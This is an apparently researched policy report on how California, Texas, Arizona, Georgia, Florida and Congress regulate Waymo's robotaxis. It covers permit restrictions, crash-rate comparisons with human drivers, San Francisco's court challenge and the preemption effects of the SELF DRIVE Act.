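On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV's main complaint was that Cruise had not properly disclosed the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and never resumed them for the public. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

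In both cases, California acted within weeks and the company then chose to stop in other states. But California's order to Cruise stopped its whole driverless service in the state, while the order to Waymo covered only one type of road and let the company keep carrying passengers on the rest.

The difference is partly due to the facts. The Cruise crash seriously injured someone, and the DMV no longer trusted what the company told it. Nobody has reported a similar accusation against Waymo. The rules had also changed. The version in force in 2024, reproduced in the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, dealt mainly with taking a permit away. The 2026 rules added narrower restrictions for cases that don't require a full suspension.

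A narrow order is easier for a regulator to use than a full suspension. If the DMV's only choices in November had been to suspend all of Waymo's rides in California or do nothing, it might have waited for a collision before acting.

### California's notices of noncompliance

Before July 2026, California police had no effective way to penalize a driverless car for a moving violation, because they had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July, an officer who sees a Waymo break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the licence plate, and confirms that the automated system was engaged.

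The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the incident as a danger to others. The DMV can then demand video, sensor data and the steering and braking commands the system issued.

Under California's new rules, a notice of a traffic violation carries no fine, although the headline of KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* calls the notices tickets. The DMV can penalize the company later by restricting, suspending or revoking its permit if violations are repeated or severe.

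A notice that can lead the DMV to restrict where Waymo operates is probably more useful than a fine. Waymo paid its Austin school-bus tickets on time, but its cars kept passing buses. Ordinary traffic fines are tiny for a company with thousands of cars, whereas it loses riders when it loses access to a road or district. But a notice has no automatic consequence. The rules do not specify how many notices should trigger an investigation, so the system depends on the DMV's willingness to act on them.

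The DMV can also demand information from a company without waiting for the police. A credible report from an agency or the public, or one on a publicly accessible platform, is enough. A video like the one from Interstate 280 would qualify. If the company fails to answer, the DMV has a further ground for suspension.

### Enforcement powers in the five states

| | California | Texas | Arizona | Georgia and Florida |
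|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict an area or road type | Yes, immediately for an imminent hazard | Yes, after notice and time to fix the problem | No specific power | No driverless permit to restrict |
| Suspend or revoke | Yes, after 30 days' notice or immediately for an imminent hazard | Yes, after notice and any review, or immediately over missing documents | Can suspend a car's registration after a request for information and a notice | No driverless permit to suspend |
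| Who decides that the company has fixed a dangerous fault | The DMV | The company certifies and explains its fix | The company certifies | No equivalent process |
| Traffic violations | Notice to the company, with no set fine | Ticket to the authorization holder | Ticket to whoever filed the written statement | Ticket to the operator in Georgia; Florida's act names nobody |

The states differ most obviously in how quickly they can act. California restricted Waymo within a week, while Texas and Arizona must give a company time to correct a dangerous fault before they act.

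The third row matters at least as much. As with the Austin school buses, if Texas had issued a notice about work zones in May, it might have ended with Waymo certifying its July software update in good faith. California, by contrast, can keep its restriction until the DMV itself is satisfied.

Georgia and Florida have the least specific tools because they never issued a permit for driverless operation. They can still enforce ordinary traffic, registration and insurance law, and a car that no longer meets the conditions in the statute can no longer legally run without a driver. Neither state's driverless-car act sets out a process for deciding whether a fleet's software is dangerous.

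California's DMV may also immediately suspend any vehicles that are subject to an open federal recall of their automated driving system, a power potentially much broader than the freeway order. Waymo's recalls usually cover most or all of its fleet, so a literal reading would let the DMV ground nearly every Waymo in the state whenever the company files one. The DMV did not do this in June, and using the power routinely would be a mistake because it would give companies a reason to delay recalls that they now file voluntarily.

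Fines are a small part of state enforcement. The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500 in 2024 for withholding information about the 2023 crash, a trivial penalty compared with losing its permits. The Texas offence of operating without authorization does not apply to an authorized company whose cars drive badly.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The freeway order appears to conflict with Waymo's safety record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes over those miles with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

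| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The comparison counts every crash in which a Waymo made contact with someone or something while in traffic, regardless of fault. Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the benchmark, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The reduction is greatest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It is smaller for front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo had 88, compared with 169 expected.

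The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo's researchers adjust the benchmark to reflect where in each city the company's cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, they also correct for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police. They make no such correction for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

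The 95% figure compares about three serious Waymo crashes, inferred from the company's numbers, with 58 for the benchmark. Chance matters with so few crashes, but the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three is about nine. Nine crashes would still be roughly 85% below the benchmark, so luck is a poor explanation for the result.

#### An independent check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the insurer-funded IIHS's own comparison, matched federal reports of Level 4 crashes with state records of crashes involving human drivers. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles.

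The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's own comparison, by contrast, San Francisco had the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%.

Both results can be right, because one counts all police-reportable crashes and the other counts only those with injuries. But Waymo's San Francisco result also depends heavily on the benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there and 1.95 in Phoenix. A state should treat Waymo's safety advantage as well supported, but its exact size in any one city as uncertain.

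### Criticism of the data

The Johns Hopkins analysis cited by Jefferson criticized the industry's safety data as limited and inconsistent. The IIHS researchers had the same problem with the data and, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or would not have been reported to police if a human had been driving.

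Missing mileage data is a more basic problem, because federal rules do not require companies to report it. Waymo is the only major robotaxi company that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so the Johns Hopkins criticism applies most to its competitors. A state cannot assume that another company's cars are as safe as Waymo's just because they use similar technology.

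For Waymo, the more serious concern is whether its research is independent. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, notes that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research it promotes. Waymo responds that the papers were peer reviewed and that researchers can get the raw data. The IIHS result makes this concern less pressing, although IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for mileage.

California's quarterly mileage reports help close the gap, but they give a total for each car, not miles by type of road. The DMV won't be able to calculate a crash rate for freeways from these reports alone.

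### What the averages cannot show

The human benchmark in Waymo's comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, where the DMV found the hazard. About a quarter of all human driving is on highways and freeways, according to Gizmodo. Waymo had carried the public on them for less than eight months of the period its data cover, with a pause that began in May.

Even a perfect record over a short distance would be weak evidence about the rate of serious crashes. If a company drives a given number of miles without a serious crash, the upper limit on its true rate, with 95% confidence, is about three divided by that number. After 10 million freeway miles without one, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per million miles, which is worse than the human benchmark of 0.21 for city streets. The 10 million figure is hypothetical because Waymo's comparison does not give its freeway mileage.

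Crash rates also exclude failures that end without a crash. The three cars near Burlingame hit nobody, so they add nothing to Waymo's injury rate. If a crew had been standing in that lane, the same error could have killed several people. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Yeshiva University, told The New York Times that freeways are in principle simpler than local roads, but the margin for error is much smaller at high speed. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour has almost seven times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 25.

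Human errors are also mostly independent, so when one driver misreads a closure, the next may notice the cones. But cars with the same software can all make the same mistake, as they did on 5 November, and an average over hundreds of millions of miles doesn't show such clusters.

### How strict should a state be?

The crash evidence is a strong argument against suspending Waymo's whole service over its freeway failures. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles on city streets than average human drivers. A full suspension would send many riders back to human drivers.

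This benefit is smaller per trip than per mile because Waymo's cars drive many miles empty, which people driving their own cars don't. Empty miles were almost half of Waymo's California total in the third quarter. But even if injuries on all those miles are included, Waymo's injury rate per mile with a rider would be roughly two thirds below the human benchmark.

Some people want a higher standard than the average driver. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still "an unlivable standard". Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that people expect the technology to be "magnitudes safer". Waymo's own data already come close to that for serious injuries on city streets, but they don't establish the same for freeways.

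The DMV's order fits this evidence well. It lets Waymo keep operating where its record is strong, but not where its record is short and the same fault has recurred. The order has drawbacks, since some trips will take longer and some riders will use the same freeways with a human driver. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicle safety, told The New York Times that it was a firmer response than regulators have usually given the industry.

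The case for requiring Waymo to prove that its next fix works rests on what happened after the last one. Waymo updated its software, judged that the cars were ready and returned to the freeways at the end of July. Just over three months later, three of its cars drove into the closure on US 101.

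## Can a city or Congress overrule the state?

A city generally cannot overrule the state. Texas, Arizona and Florida bar local rules on driverless cars, and California gives the main decisions to state agencies. San Francisco went to court over one of those decisions and lost. Congress could override the states, but as of early December 2026 it had not passed any of the bills that would do so.

### State bans on city rules

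The Texas Legislature's 2025 act bars cities and counties from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on how automated vehicles or their driving systems operate. A franchise is a kind of licence that cities have traditionally required of taxi companies. Austin therefore can't cap Waymo's fleet, set its hours or make it apply for a franchise. The 2017 law applied the same ban to state agencies. The 2025 act put a state agency in charge of authorizations, and it bars agencies only from discriminating against automated vehicles and the companies that operate them.

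Arizona's 2021 act bars cities and counties from adding requirements, and Florida's 2019 act bars local taxes, fees and for-hire rules for driverless cars. Local police can still enforce ordinary traffic law, as the Austin school district's police did when they ticketed Waymo for passing school buses.

California gets a similar result by leaving the decisions to the DMV and the CPUC. Local authorities regulate taxis, but Waymo is legally a charter-party carrier, which puts it under the CPUC. A city can comment on an application but cannot veto it.

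### San Francisco's lawsuit

The CPUC voted 3–1 to approve Waymo's paid driverless service on 10 August 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), and approved Cruise's application the same day. Within a week, the San Francisco City Attorney (2023) asked the CPUC to suspend both approvals, objecting that the companies could now expand without limits on area, hours or fleet size. In the city's request for a rehearing, its transport agency, SFMTA, added that San Francisco had no tools to enforce traffic law against the cars.

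The CPUC refused the rehearing in November, and the city sued on 11 December, according to the Washington Examiner's *San Francisco sues California commission for allowing self-driving vehicle expansion*. The city argued in the state Court of Appeal that the CPUC had ignored evidence of unsafe driving and neglected its duty to promote public safety. NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, reported that the city also petitioned the California Supreme Court over the lack of an environmental review. Neither case stopped the service, and Waymo won approval for Los Angeles while the first was pending.

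The Court of Appeal ruled for the CPUC on 14 January 2025. As Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains, a court can reverse the CPUC's findings only if "no reasonable person could reach the conclusions it did". The city's four main arguments all failed under that test:

- **Public safety.** The city said the CPUC had looked only at passengers. The court held that the CPUC could leave road safety to the DMV, which knew far more about it.
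- **Procedure.** The city said the permit was too controversial for an advice letter. The court held that the CPUC could choose its own procedure and had authorized this one in 2020.
- **Waymo's record.** The court found that the incidents were few and relatively minor. It also rejected the city's estimate that the cars crashed more often than average human drivers, because the city had extrapolated from limited data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025).
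- **Traffic violations.** The CPUC denies or revokes a permit only for "repeated or egregious" violations, and the court considered Waymo's isolated.

The court decided only that the CPUC had acted reasonably, which is much easier to show than that its policy was right. It also pointed out that nobody had challenged the CPUC's 2020 decision to focus on passengers. By 2023 San Francisco was contesting how the CPUC applied that policy.

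Cities have a better chance to change the policy itself in the rulemaking that the CPUC opened in August 2025. They can also bring new evidence against an existing service, since the CPUC can modify, suspend or revoke its authorization. The freeway failures of 2026 are much closer to "repeated" violations than anything the court considered.

### Bills to give California cities a say

State Senator Dave Cortese has tried twice to change the law. His first bill, SB 915, would have let cities with at least 250,000 residents pass ordinances on driverless services to protect public health, safety and welfare, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 915 (Cortese)* (2024). The Senate passed it 26–9. The bill would not have helped South San Francisco, which had protested Waymo's expansion but has far fewer residents than the bill required.

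Cortese withdrew SB 915 in 2024 after the committee's analysis proposed amendments that he said would have gutted local control, GovTech reported. Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, told GovTech that companies might have had to follow different rules in adjacent cities. This is a problem in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, where an ordinary taxi ride can cross several city boundaries. A bill limited to matters such as loading zones and street closures would have caused less trouble than one that also let each city set hours or fleet sizes.

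Cortese's second bill, SB 1246, is narrower. According to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), it sets requirements for remote staff, local technicians who deal with incidents, and emergency response. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) argued on behalf of California's cities that companies had no duty to send anyone to a stalled car, which could leave local emergency crews to deal with it. The service workers' union SEIU 1021 cited the gridlock in San Francisco during the December 2025 power cut and on the following Fourth of July.

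The legislature passed SB 1246, which IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) described as law on 2 October. From 2028, companies must provide stronger support, and local governments can fine them up to $10,000 when their cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

The fines give cities a power they lacked in 2023, but the 30-minute threshold is high, and an obstruction can be serious well before then. The Waymo that blocked an ambulance in Austin in March 2026 would not have qualified for a fine, because a police officer moved it within two minutes of arriving. The requirement for local technicians may help more, since it could shorten obstructions. Cities still have no say over where Waymo operates or how many cars it runs.

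### Airports

A city has more control over property it owns. An airport can decide which companies pick up passengers at its terminals and on what terms. In September 2025, the city-owned airports of San Francisco and San José gave Waymo permission to start testing. San Francisco set out stages, beginning with a specialist at the wheel and ending with public rides.

A city can keep control over robotaxi service at its airport even when the state bans city regulation, as San Antonio did. Waymo began offering rides to and from San Antonio International Airport on 14 October 2026, the same day it opened its service in the city to everyone. Texas had authorized Waymo's service months earlier, but it was still up to the airport to arrange pick-ups. Nevada's order likewise requires Waymo to get separate permission from Clark County before it serves the Las Vegas airport.

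Airport trips are valuable, so a city can bargain over airport access. But refusing access may inconvenience the city's own travellers, and it does not affect Waymo's trips elsewhere. San Francisco could keep Waymo away from its terminals while the CPUC let the company carry passengers throughout the city.

### What federal law already controls

Federal law preempts some state rules on vehicles. If a federal safety standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. A state could not, for example, set a different braking standard for new cars. But NHTSA has no standard for how well an automated system drives, which leaves California's DMV free to judge that.

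This could change without a new law. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. If NHTSA adopts them as a federal safety standard, states will have to drop any conflicting performance standards. How much authority California loses would depend on which driving behaviours the standard covers.

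#### The exemption limit

A manufacturer whose car does not meet the federal standards can ask NHTSA to exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) describes the exemption Zoox received in July as the first commercial one for a driverless car.

The limit matters much less to Waymo because its cars keep a steering wheel and pedals. If they needed an exemption, Waymo would take more than six years to add the roughly 16,000 cars it plans to add by the end of 2027.

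### The bills in Congress

Several bills would create national rules for automated vehicles, but they cover different kinds of vehicle.

| Bill | Vehicles | Limit on state rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4661 (2025) | Commercial motor vehicles | Would override state requirements for a human driver | Not law |
| SELF DRIVE Act (2026) | Automated vehicles generally | Would bar some state restrictions and crash-reporting rules | Not law; a subcommittee advanced it in February |
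| BUILD America 250 Act (2026) | Commercial motor vehicles | Would apply existing federal preemption to automated vehicles | Not law; a committee approved it in May |

H.R. 4661 probably wouldn't solve Waymo's problem in New York. Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would preempt state laws requiring drivers in commercial vehicles. But federal law generally defines a commercial motor vehicle as one that is heavy, has many seats or carries hazardous materials. An ordinary Waymo car meets none of these criteria, even though the company uses it commercially.

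The BUILD America 250 Act has the same limitation. This $580 billion highway bill, which the House transport committee approved 62–2 on 22 May, includes a section on automated trucks and buses. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes that section in detail, although its title is premature because only the committee had voted.

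#### The SELF DRIVE Act

The bill that matters most to Waymo is the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta introduced on 5 February. Before selling an automated vehicle or putting it into interstate commerce, a manufacturer would have to write a safety case showing that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer would have to give NHTSA the safety case on request but would not need the agency's approval.

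Once a manufacturer has a safety case, no state or city could enforce a rule that "prohibits in whole or in part" the manufacture, sale, import or introduction into interstate commerce of its vehicles. States also could not require manufacturers to report serious crashes to them, and would instead get that information from a national database, subject to confidentiality rules.

The bill preserves state and local authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, inspections, insurance and congestion, among other matters. It does not mention licences to carry passengers for hire. It also would not give cities any power their state has taken away, so Austin still could not cap Waymo's fleet to reduce congestion.

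Another clause would stop federal standards from requiring manual controls in a vehicle built only for driverless use, as long as a passenger can order it to stop safely and then get out. The bill leaves the exemption limit unchanged, but fewer manufacturers would need an exemption, which would help Zoox more than Waymo.

### What the SELF DRIVE Act would change in New York

Some descriptions of the bill suggest it would open New York to robotaxis. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) says it would preempt state laws on autonomous vehicles. In *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley reads the clause as preventing states from restricting vehicles that have a compliant safety case.

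The bill's wording may not override New York's rule, which requires a licensed driver in the car but does not forbid anyone to make, sell or import a driverless one. The state could also defend the rule as a traffic law, because the bill preserves traffic laws. Waymo could answer that requiring a driver in a driverless car is, in practice, a partial ban on selling it. New York has the better argument on the current text, but the courts would probably have to decide.

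Even if Waymo won, it would still need permission to charge fares in New York City, where the Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses taxis and ride-hailing cars. The bill would probably not override the city's licensing rules, because a rule about who may carry paying passengers does not prevent a manufacturer from selling a car. But the city might not be able to require a human driver as a condition of a taxi licence, because Waymo could challenge that condition on the same grounds as the state's rule.

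### What it would change in California

The DMV's deployment permit is more vulnerable to federal preemption than New York's driver rule. A DMV official decides whether the driving system poses an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. Under the bill, the manufacturer would decide that for itself in a federal safety case, using a standard worded almost identically. A court could find that California was blocking a vehicle that Congress had allowed onto the market. California would argue that its permit controls the use of public roads, not the sale of cars.

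If California could no longer require a permit, it could also lose the powers attached to it. The DMV took Waymo off the freeways in November by restricting its permits. Without permits to restrict, the state would have to justify a similar order as a traffic or congestion measure, or wait for NHTSA to act. The ban on state crash-reporting rules is clearer and would probably end the DMV's own requirement to report serious crashes. The quarterly reports on mileage and stalled cars would be more likely to survive, because they do not concern individual crashes.

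The CPUC's permit to carry paying passengers and California's $5 million insurance requirement would probably survive. If the DMV permit disappeared, though, the CPUC would have to revise its rules, because a company must now hold the DMV permit before it can apply for the CPUC's. The CPUC would also lose its main reason for leaving road safety to the DMV. The Court of Appeal accepted that approach in 2025 because the DMV was already handling road safety.

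### Status in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act has made little progress since February. FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) records that a subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on 10 February to send it to the full House Energy and Commerce Committee. Smart Cities Dive (2026) attributes that vote to the full committee, which makes the bill seem further along than it was. Representative Debbie Dingell, originally a co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against the draft, though she still expected Congress to reach a bipartisan agreement.

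Supporters hoped to add the bill to the highway package, but the package has stalled too. The House put off a floor vote until after its August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). Congress then extended the existing highway law until 11 December (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). In the Senate, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz told a hearing he hoped to include a section on autonomous vehicles, but his committee had not yet released a bill, the Miami Herald reported.

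Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will then control the House. Rick Larsen, the likely chair of the House transport committee, has said he will not start the highway bill "from scratch", according to Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. That improves the prospects of the rules for trucks. It helps the SELF DRIVE Act less, which belongs to a different committee and never had Democratic support in its current form.

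In 2017, a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill for automated vehicles, but senators grew more concerned about its broad preemption of state rules, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. Even senators who supported the bill wanted it to specify that states and cities could still enforce traffic law.

### The arguments for and against a national rule

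The industry wants one set of requirements. *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026) asks the Senate for a comprehensive federal framework. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz* argues that inconsistent state laws have slowed the technology's adoption. The National Federation of the Blind's *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science, and Technology Committee leaders* (2026) calls a national framework urgent for seven million blind and low-vision Americans.

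The case for national rules is strongest for vehicle design. A company cannot sensibly build different braking or steering systems for each state, and crossing from Nevada into California does not make a safe car unsafe. National reporting would also help. The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to report their driverless mileage every quarter for at least five years, which Arizona and Texas do not require today.

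State transport officials want states and localities to keep primary authority over the rules of the road. One reason is that city officials know which streets flood and where ambulances need to pass. A more pressing reason is that the federal government does not yet have a replacement for California's oversight. The bill would give NHTSA until September 2027 to issue its safety-case standard, but states could lose some of their powers as soon as a manufacturer had written its own safety case.

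California restricted Waymo through the freeway order six days after its cars entered a closure on US 101, whereas an NHTSA defect investigation generally takes at least four months. A national law could avoid that delay by requiring NHTSA to approve the safety case, or by letting states impose temporary restrictions when a car creates an immediate danger. Representative Kevin Mullin has proposed a more limited national rule, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, to keep the cars from impeding emergency crews. San Francisco's leaders support it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).
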